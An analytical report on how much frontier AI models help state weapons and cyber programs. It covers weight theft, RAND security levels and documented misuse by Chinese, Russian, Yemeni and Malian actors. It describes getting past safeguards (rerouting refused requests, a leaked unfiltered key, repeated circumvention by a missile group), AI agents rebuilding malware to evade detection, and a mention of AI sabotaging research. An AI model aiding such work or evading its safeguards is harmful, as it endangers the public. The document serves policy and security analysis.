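Some arithmetic shows the problem. Let q be the chance that the state holds a current stolen copy, Uₚ the uplift it would get from the product if the safeguards failed, and Uₛ the uplift from the copy. If a state with the copy gains nothing more from the product, the total uplift from B's model is

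(1 − q) × Uₚ + q × Uₛ

Say that Uₚ is 10 percentage points and Uₛ is 12, because the state can train its copy further on secret data. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Chance that the state has a copy | Uplift through the product | Uplift through theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

As theft gets easier, the product looks safer, while the model does more harm.

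The theft does matter for one narrow decision, whether to add another filter to the product. If B has already trained a model and can't secure it, a state may get the weights whether or not B sells access, so B can fairly say that the filter would make little difference to that state. But the 12 points still result from B's decision to train the model and keep it on machines that the state can break into, and B needs a safety argument for that decision too.

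Every developer can also use theft from a rival as an excuse. If developers A and B are equally easy to steal from, each can say that the state would otherwise have stolen the other's model. This is similar to the case of the three developers who each add nothing.

### How hard it is to stop a state

The usual measure of weight security comes from RAND, an American research institute that advises the US government on national security. Its 2024 report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attacks on AI developers into five classes by the attacker's resources and defines five security levels. A developer at a given level can probably stop attacks up to the class with the same number. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the report, published a summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that counts 38 distinct ways attackers could reach the weights.

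| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough upper limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional, opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | A hundred people, a year, $10 million, help from a state |
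| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion, methods years ahead of public knowledge |

These classes describe operations, so a single country can appear in several of them. The United States, China and Russia could plausibly mount an attack of the fifth class, and Britain and Israel probably could too, but even these countries can't give many targets that much attention at once. North Korea can probably mount attacks of the fourth class on some targets, and Iran may be able to as well. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Most governments probably have no comparable capability.

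So the argument that a state could steal the weights applies to only a handful of countries. Even there, the intelligence service that stole the weights would have to share them with the weapons laboratory that wants them, which intelligence services don't always do.

### What developers say they can withstand

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy at the time also covered state hackers who attack many targets broadly, but it excluded state programs that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups of similar ability. The stated reason for excluding them was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

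This argument defends weaker security with the claim that states gain little. The claim relies on tests of the model, not on the possibility of theft, so it isn't circular. But the tests were too narrow to support it fully. They tested for the next thresholds up, which concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. Cyber operations had no threshold, only an "ongoing assessment". This omission is awkward because any state capable of stealing the weights has a hacking unit that could use them.

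Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its promise to protect the weights from theft by its own staff. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state, and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic explains in the policy's version history that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared method of getting past the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It therefore judged that the few employees who could steal the weights didn't change the risk much. In AI research, the threat it had in mind was the AI itself sabotaging the company's work, which could happen without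 anyone stealing the weights.

This reasoning makes sense for amateurs but not for states. A state needs only one copy of the weights, and one well-placed employee might be enough to get it.

Critics doubted that Anthropic could stop even the attackers its security commitments covered. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that these attackers include corporate espionage teams, and argues that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing power.

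Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends that the industry use different levels of security at different thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", adjusted for the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Anthropic doesn't promise SL4 in its own plan.

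Level 4 might not be enough either. At the automated-research threshold, the recommended argument has to cover top-tier states. If one of them made the theft a top priority, its attack would be in the fifth class, which level 4 is not designed to stop.

Anthropic restated the limits of its protections in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of the report, the protections still do not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that use previously unknown chains of software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

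OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists types of security controls without specifying which attackers they have to stop. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. In the 2025 versions of its framework, it recommended level 2 for models that could help substantially with weapons or cyberattacks. That level isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate, let alone an intelligence service. It recommended level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it.

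*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newest outside judgment of the two companies, from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. Whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below level 3 hardly matters for the argument about states, since neither would stop a state determined to get its weights, as Anthropic concedes in its August report.

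### The gap between the two arguments

A developer's argument for deploying a model typically covers individuals and small teams. If someone asks about states, the developer can answer that a capable state would steal the weights anyway, so states are a matter for the security team. The developer then excludes states from the security argument as well, on the grounds that the model would not help them much. Neither argument covers states, because in each the developer relies on the other to do so.

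Anthropic has not combined the two arguments in this way, but the gap appears when its deployment and security commitments are read together. The gap may have been harmless in 2025, because if the tests were accurate and Opus 4 gave state programs little help, it didn't matter much that a state could steal the model.

That reason had weakened by June 2026, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards, which is what a thief could run, would significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Yet in August the security protections still did not cover the same kinds of attacker. Excluding them could be right if the states able to steal the model have the least to learn from it, as may be true of some top-tier weapons programs. But showing this would require evidence about each program, since a state with an excellent hacking service can have a mid-tier biological weapons program.

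Neither argument covers theft of the weights, and better safeguards on the product can make that gap more important. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get the same help without stealing.

A developer could close the gap in its risk assessment without perfect security. It could estimate the chance that a state steals the weights, multiply that by an estimate of how much the state would gain, and include the result in the residual risk. The result would be rough, but leaving it out treats the risk from theft as zero.

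### Has any state stolen frontier weights?

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier developer's weights. In the best-known leak, which did not involve espionage, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in 2023 after Meta had shared them with researchers.

Intruders and dishonest employees have taken information other than model weights from AI companies. In 2023, a hacker copied discussions about AI technology from OpenAI's internal staff forum but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with Chinese companies, Ding had taken confidential files on Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. The charges didn't concern model weights.

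A breach at Anthropic's suppliers gave access closer to what a state might want. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or entered the company's core networks.

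The same filters had been off for almost a year for everyone doing this kind of work, about 50,000 people whom only the vendors had vetted. Anthropic searched the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Still, a state that wanted unfiltered answers might have found it easier to get someone hired as a data labeller than to steal the weights. As with theft, any uplift would come from the developer's own model, so this access can't count as an independent alternative.

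The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A state that stole weights would keep the theft secret, and the victim might not notice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a theft has occurred and that, if one has, there is a 30% chance the public would have heard about it. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%.

There is also some indirect evidence against theft. In September 2026, US security agencies warned that six Chinese AI companies had used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company with those models' weights would have had much less reason to distill them, which suggests that the six companies didn't have the weights. This is weaker evidence about Chinese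 intelligence services, which could have kept a stolen copy to themselves.

### What a thief still needs

Getting the weights out takes time because the files are so large. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy it in under eight hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 32 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the developer many more chances to notice. Anthropic therefore limits the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, and hopes eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. These limits are less effective against someone who can carry the weights out on a storage device.

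A thief also needs engineers who can make the model work and, as with an open-weight model, chips to run it. Developers of open-weight models usually publish software and instructions for running them, but a thief may have to write software to replace the developer's own. A top-tier program could probably do this, but a low-capability one might not be able to.

The weights also don't include the knowledge needed to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes that knowledge as spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's expertise, so a thief can't take it as a single file. A state with only the weights can train the model further, but it can't easily keep pace with the company that made it.

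A stolen copy therefore becomes outdated as newer models are released. Anthropic introduced four Mythos models between April and November 2026, so a thief who wanted every version would have had to succeed four times in about seven months. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of getting all four would be about 6%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because undetected access could make the next theft easier and discovery could prevent further thefts.

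Open-weight models further shorten the useful life of a stolen copy. According to AISI's December comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 in cyber operations after five months, so a copy of Mythos 5 stolen in June would by then have given a hacking unit little that it couldn't download. A state that wants to stay ahead of open-weight models has to keep stealing newer frontier models, and whenever it fails, the public product may again be the best model it can get.

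## Do well-equipped states still seek out frontier models?

In theory, a state with its own experts, a domestic model and a fair chance of stealing weights has little need for an account with an American AI company. The account is also a risk, because the company can read the state's requests, close the account, warn the victims and report what it learns to its own government. If the alternatives were as good as the American model, careful states would likely avoid using it.

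Some don't, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described groups linked to China or Russia using their models. Economists call this evidence revealed preference, because we can infer what people value from what they choose, especially when they give something up to get it. Its big advantage over the trials with volunteers is that the users were real spies and weapons researchers, but it is easy to read too much into it.

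### Two espionage campaigns

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among roughly 30 targets. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

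Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack on it, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking the result. The tools were mostly standard open-source ones. So the group seems to have used Claude mainly for labour. The argument that states gain little from frontier models is weakest for this kind of use.

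If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's output, which often overstated findings and sometimes included invented ones, such as passwords that didn't work. The five-to-ten figure is also relative to doing everything by hand, not to using the best open-weight model of September 2025.

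Several security specialists doubted the story when it appeared. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, a well-known security researcher, said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and he and others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack that outsiders could check. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. (Meta published open-weight models, so it had a stake in that argument too.)

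Tentler's objection has weakened the most, because models have since become much better at hacking. That improvement doesn't prove that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in 2025, a figure that still rests on Anthropic's own analysis of its records. Anthropic more or less concedes Beaumont's point about novelty. The point matters less than it may seem, because a spy agency can gain a lot from doing familiar things to more targets.

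The second campaign is better documented. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets were consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. This time Anthropic published technical traces, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. Microsoft had described part of the operation in July, when it linked attacks on hotel Wi-Fi providers to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's findings support Anthropic's account of who was attacking whom, though not of how much the AI contributed.

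The operator used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. After stealing the development software for a drone's vision system, the operator spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. AI agents also watched for security products that had begun to detect the group's malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow a spy agency by making it replace its tools, but this delays the agency much less if replacement is nearly automatic.

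Midnight Blizzard has been breaking into governments for well over a decade, and probably few hacking programs need expert advice less. Yet it built a whole workflow around a foreign company's model, which is decent evidence against the claim that top-tier programs have no use for frontier models. This fits a weaker claim, that such programs gain speed and capacity but no new abilities. Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on a technique that defenders had never seen.

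A third group's ties to the state are less clear. Its members were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations and used Claude around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products. One part of this work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group also collected material on foreign armed forces that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But two of its operators were undergraduates, and all its hands-on break-ins were against victims inside China. They may have been contractors, or students hoping to become contractors, so the case is weak evidence of what a well-equipped state agency needs.

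### A weapons researcher with two models

The most direct test of the argument comes from electronic warfare, which is the detecting, jamming or deceiving of an opponent's radar and communications. Anthropic found a China-based user who was building software to analyse an opponent's air defences and plan how to suppress them. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic judged the user to be a defence researcher with links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

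The researcher used Claude despite also having a self-hosted model running on an internal network, and connected the new software to that model.

Anthropic doesn't explain why. Perhaps Claude was better at programming, and the local model was for data that couldn't leave the building. If so, the two models were complements, and the local one could not adequately replace Claude for writing the software. Or perhaps Claude was merely more pleasant to use. The case also gives the other side of the argument some support, since the researcher seems to have considered the local model good enough to build into the finished product.

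This was one of six cases involving conventional weapons, of which three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Much of the work in the other Chinese and Russian cases was programming or paperwork:

- A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. The user also had it criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would.
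- The head of a three-person Chinese team used Claude to gather public information on foreign directed-energy weapons and write briefings for senior officials.
- A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used it to write tender documents and find intermediaries for goods that European suppliers couldn't legally sell to Russia.
- A small Russian team wrote and tested software for a swarm of attack drones. The team claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify, and Anthropic assessed that it was freelance and not a state body.

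The paperwork matters, because a weapon isn't being built while it waits for approval, and a faster proposal could bring it forward by months. But many models can write a long proposal tolerably well, including ones a Chinese manufacturer could run itself.

### What Google and OpenAI found

In January 2025, Google's threat analysts found that state-sponsored groups, including Chinese and Russian ones, were using Gemini to fix code and research software flaws. According to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, these groups were "largely unsuccessful" at getting past the safeguards or gaining new offensive abilities. By November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers who had moved beyond productivity gains and were running live operations with malware that calls on an AI model.

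The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that one China-linked group used Gemini to look for flaws in routers and similar devices. Another, APT27, used it to speed up development of software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from. The report also describes a suspected China-linked group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology company. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Google added in September that another Chinese group, APT24, was using Gemini for tasks ranging from intelligence gathering to influence operations.

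The Russian examples in May were less impressive. Malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of harmless code, apparently written by a model as camouflage. One program checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in force. Almost any model could write such code. Google also says that attackers, like everyone else, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting. The first attack Google found that exploited an unknown flaw and that it believes was developed with AI came from criminals, not a state.

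OpenAI's latest report, from 8 October 2026, is about propaganda, so it bears on weapons and hacking only indirectly, but it shows how mundane a state-linked group's use of a frontier model can be. A Russian operation controlled a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated it the most far-reaching influence operation it had yet disrupted. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to fake some leaked documents, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior.

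OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so these people went to some trouble to use it for their office reports. An open-weight model would have worked nearly as well. They may have chosen ChatGPT because it was familiar, the same reason many other people use it at work.

### Five biological cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological research and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so the cases can't be attributed to China or Russia. All five involved users in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

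| Research | Link to a state | What happened with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it spread better and evade immunity | State grant, for work at a military research institute | Filters blocked help with the grant application; Claude later edited some of the research write-ups |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Not specified | Filters confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
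| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | State-associated laboratory | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, with software for optimising them | State-supported program | Work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | National research program | Work went ahead largely unimpeded |

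Every project had a plausible peaceful purpose. The venom researcher wanted new painkillers and antidepressants. The orthopoxvirus application proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone keep or strengthen that gene's effect. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

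Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, went further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," he told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work on a virus. Weber may have information that the public lacks, but the published cases don't establish that any of these people were developing weapons.

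Claude seems to have contributed much more in some cases than in others. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filters blocked high-risk biology on the better models. Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. By contrast, Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan for the orthopoxvirus application, which would save a scientist many days of work. It is impossible to tell from the application alone whether Opus 5 supplied anything the scientist couldn't have written.

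The researcher in the bird flu case quite possibly had a better model available than Sonnet 4, which was a year old when Anthropic discovered the case in May 2026. By then, DeepSeek V4 Pro was free to download and had roughly matched a model newer than Sonnet 4 in CAISI's general tests, though we don't know how it compares with Sonnet 4 on virology. Yet the researcher kept using Sonnet 4, which belonged to a foreign company with a record of every message. If the researcher did have a better option, people's choice of a model is poor evidence that it is the best they can get.

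### What use can and can't reveal

The inference from use to benefit can be written as an inequality. Let *b* be what a program thinks it gains each month by using the foreign model instead of its best alternative. It will use the foreign model if

b > price + effort of getting access + (chance of detection × loss if detected)

Suppose access costs a hacking unit $1,000 a month, including the effort, and the unit sees a 10% monthly chance of a detection that would cost it $20,000 in lost work. The right-hand side is then $3,000. If the unit uses the model, we learn that it values the advantage at more than $3,000 a month. It could be $4,000 or $4 million. (The numbers are invented.)

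A state's use of a model therefore shows only that it expected to gain at least as much as it expected to lose. The Russian report-writers probably had very little to lose. The Midnight Blizzard operator seems to have had much more to lose, since Anthropic got a detailed view of the group's tools and targets, published some of it and shared intelligence with the authorities. If a spy agency expected this and went ahead, it must have valued Claude a great deal, but it may not have expected to get caught, or may not have much minded losing tools that its agents could rebuild.

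It also matters whether the state or an individual employee chose the model. The electronic-warfare researcher showed an American company a simulated campaign against Taiwan, which the Academy of Military Sciences seems very unlikely to have approved. An employee who uses a better tool to finish a project sooner gets the benefit, while the state bears most of the risk. So when someone in a state program uses Claude, the reason may be lax discipline rather than a considered judgment that the program needs it.

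The quantity *b* measures value to the user, not harm. A model that does the job of a hundred clerks could be worth millions to a ministry without making any weapon more likely to work.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, because a provider can observe only its own users. Suppose there are 100 comparable state hacking units. If 90 are content with domestic models and ten use Claude, Anthropic might catch all ten. If all 100 use Claude, Anthropic might still catch only ten. It could publish the same report in both cases, although ten times as many units use Claude in the second. Martin notes that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects, and even those would cover only detected users.

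The sample isn't a random selection of detected users either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which probably makes state use look more sophisticated than it usually is. But the most skilled users are presumably the hardest to catch, which could make state use look less sophisticated. The closest thing to a total count comes from Anthropic, which searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

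Some people in Anthropic's records hadn't chosen Claude. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu. Moonshot had silently passed the request to Claude, which let it collect Claude's answers for distillation. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Both users had picked a Chinese model for sensitive state work, as the argument about alternatives predicts. We know about them only because their requests happened to reach an American company. Anthropic can't see users whose requests stayed with Moonshot or DeepSeek, and there may be a great many of them.

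The companies also have an interest in how they present these cases. Anthropic closed its 2025 report by arguing that the abilities that let attackers use Claude also make it crucial for defence. It concluded from the biological cases that the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities is through programs for trusted users, and it runs such programs. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published in November on the same day as a new threat report, promotes a Google product that uses Gemini to stop such threats. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports on foreign interference in a debate about the company's own industry.

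None of this means the cases are false. Admitting that Russian spies built an operation around its product is embarrassing for a company, and a purely self-interested one might keep quiet. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, made roughly this point about Anthropic's report, and Martin quotes his warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it. The companies' interests are a reason to trust their descriptions of what happened more than the adjectives they use.

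### When the model refuses

After a refusal or a ban, a program has to use something else, so what it does then is better evidence about its alternatives than what it does while the model is helping.

The clearest example comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), which describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the organisation ran itself, most of them apparently Chinese. The refusal doesn't seem to have stopped the campaign, though OpenAI can't tell whether it made the campaign slower or worse.

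The platform in the chikungunya case worked the same way. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Its developer built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Sending refused requests to another model supports the argument about alternatives, because it means these scientists had another source of answers to the most dangerous questions. Claude's filters may have changed little except which company received those questions. But if the other model had been just as good at everything, the operator could have dropped Claude and avoided a lot of trouble. Coming back after a ban is also better evidence of demand than a first visit, because by then the operator knew how Anthropic would respond.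 The operator was running a business, though, and may have wanted Claude because customers asked for it by name.

Anthropic doesn't name the fallback, so it is unclear whether American companies could have kept it from these scientists. None could have if it was an open-weight model, but if it was another American company's closed model, that company and Anthropic might have done so by acting together. Hacking groups also keep fallbacks. Google found one China-linked group pooling accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models so that losing any one of them would hardly affect it.

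Other groups have used open-weight models instead. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025 that malware it linked to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate its instructions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that some Chinese-language users who turned to ChatGPT for help with malware also asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek. In those cases the work was simple enough for a weaker model.

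In the bird flu case, the filters reduced the help the researcher got, because the researcher moved down to weaker Claude models and stayed there. The program had alternatives, so the filters had this effect only because the researcher didn't look for a better model. A state that cared about the result could have told the researcher to switch.

Comparing an operation before and after a ban could in principle measure marginal uplift directly. If the Midnight Blizzard operator broke into ten organisations a month with Claude and seven a month after losing it, the difference would be a rough estimate. But Anthropic can't see an operation after it closes the accounts. Microsoft, Google and the intelligence agencies that track the same group through its victims could see what happened next, though none of them seems to have published such a comparison.

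## Which less advanced state programs gain the most?

Russian spies and Chinese defence researchers use American models even though they have good alternatives. A poorer or less experienced program has fewer alternatives, so it might gain more. But it may also lack the equipment and staff to act on a model's advice. This suggests that the biggest gains go to a mid-level program that has money, materials and trained staff but lacks one kind of expertise.

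### Why the peak might be in the middle

Suppose a program succeeds only if it has the physical means (materials, equipment and people to use them) and also gets the specialist work right. Let *m* be the chance that its means are adequate, *e* the chance that it gets the specialist work right with its own experts and any other models it has, and *a* the same chance with the new model added. If means and expertise are independent,

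uplift = m × (a − e)

In this example with invented numbers, the new model raises *e*, a program's chance of getting the specialist work right, to 0.7 unless it is already higher. A top-tier program with *e* = 0.9 gains nothing. A mid-tier program with *m* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2 gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A low-capability program with *m* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.1 gains only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Which programs gain the most depends on the assumptions. If the means cost almost nothing, *m* is close to 1 for everyone, and the programs with the least expertise gain the most. If only experts can get good work out of the model, the top-tier program may gain the most. The gain could therefore peak at a different level of advancement for missile programs than for hacking units.

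### What British intelligence expected

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which draws on classified intelligence, has published forecasts that separate attackers by skill. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, estimated how much AI would help three groups over the next two years. Its scale, from lowest to highest, was "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

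| Task | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
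| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

No row shows the middle group gaining more than all the others. The NCSC expected it to gain the least in malware and exploits, where the hypothesis predicts it would gain the most. The NCSC thought AI could produce malware that evades security filters only after training on a large stock of high-quality examples, which perhaps only the most capable states had. The middle group had skilled hackers but lacked the data and the money.

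The forecast for novices is less clear. The table shows moderate uplift for them in malware and exploits, but according to the accompanying text, any uplift there is likely to go to attackers who are already capable. The table also has no column for weak states, although such a state might well employ the hackers for hire in the bottom group.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. A state that builds its own AI may therefore gain the most from AI overall but very little from any one American company's model. A state that depends on other people's models may gain less overall but lose more if a company cuts off its access, unless an open-weight model is nearly as good.

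These forecasts have aged quickly. The 2024 one explicitly assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI. In December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a title that would have seemed out of place two years earlier. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from November, extends the outlook to 2028.

Today's models can find flaws and build exploits without any training data from the attacker, so a mid-tier cyber unit no longer needs its own stock of malware. That need was the main reason to expect mid-tier units to gain less than both weaker and stronger ones. Its removal doesn't show that they now gain the most.

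The harm attackers cause may also lag behind their abilities. In November 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents because attackers can now find long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit those weaknesses.

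### Guided weapons in northern Yemen

The published case that best fits the hypothesis comes from northern Yemen. Anthropic found a group there working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider.

The group already had rocket hardware and some expertise in using it. The group used Claude in place of software engineers to write and test the software that steers a weapon in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it got around the safeguards often enough to keep going.

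The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

The failed test doesn't establish that the model gave no real uplift, because well-staffed missile programs also fail early tests and the public account doesn't establish whether the software was at fault. Without Claude, the group might not have reached a test at all, or it might have reached one a year later with an open-weight model. The case shows that a model can do much of a software team's work for a weapons program, but not how much closer that brought the group to a working weapon.

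The group had been using Claude in place of engineers until Anthropic banned its accounts. By then, Claude had helped it build a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software, so the group could keep using the toolkit after the ban.

The link to a state is weak, since Anthropic names no government or armed group. The Houthi movement is the obvious suspect because it has controlled most of northern Yemen for over a decade and has built up a missile arsenal with Iranian help, but location alone doesn't prove a connection. If the group did work for the Houthis, Iranian engineers could have given it the same help.

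Anthropic adds that all the groups it caught developing weapons already had the relevant hardware and expertise. This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test it strongly. A program without a rocket has little reason to ask for guidance software, so it would be unlikely to appear in the records even if a model could help it in other ways.

### A surveillance system for Mali

In Mali, one person did work that would normally take an engineering department. Anthropic describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can identify people by voice and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the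 dossier tool.

The intelligence service already had a government's power over phone companies and access to the national identity registry, both of which are hard to buy. It also had at least one capable engineer and AI models it could run on its own machines. Claude supplied most of the engineering labour. In the formula, *m* was high and *e* was low.

The state link is fairly firm. Anthropic names the agency outright and is less certain only about the consultant's location and employment.

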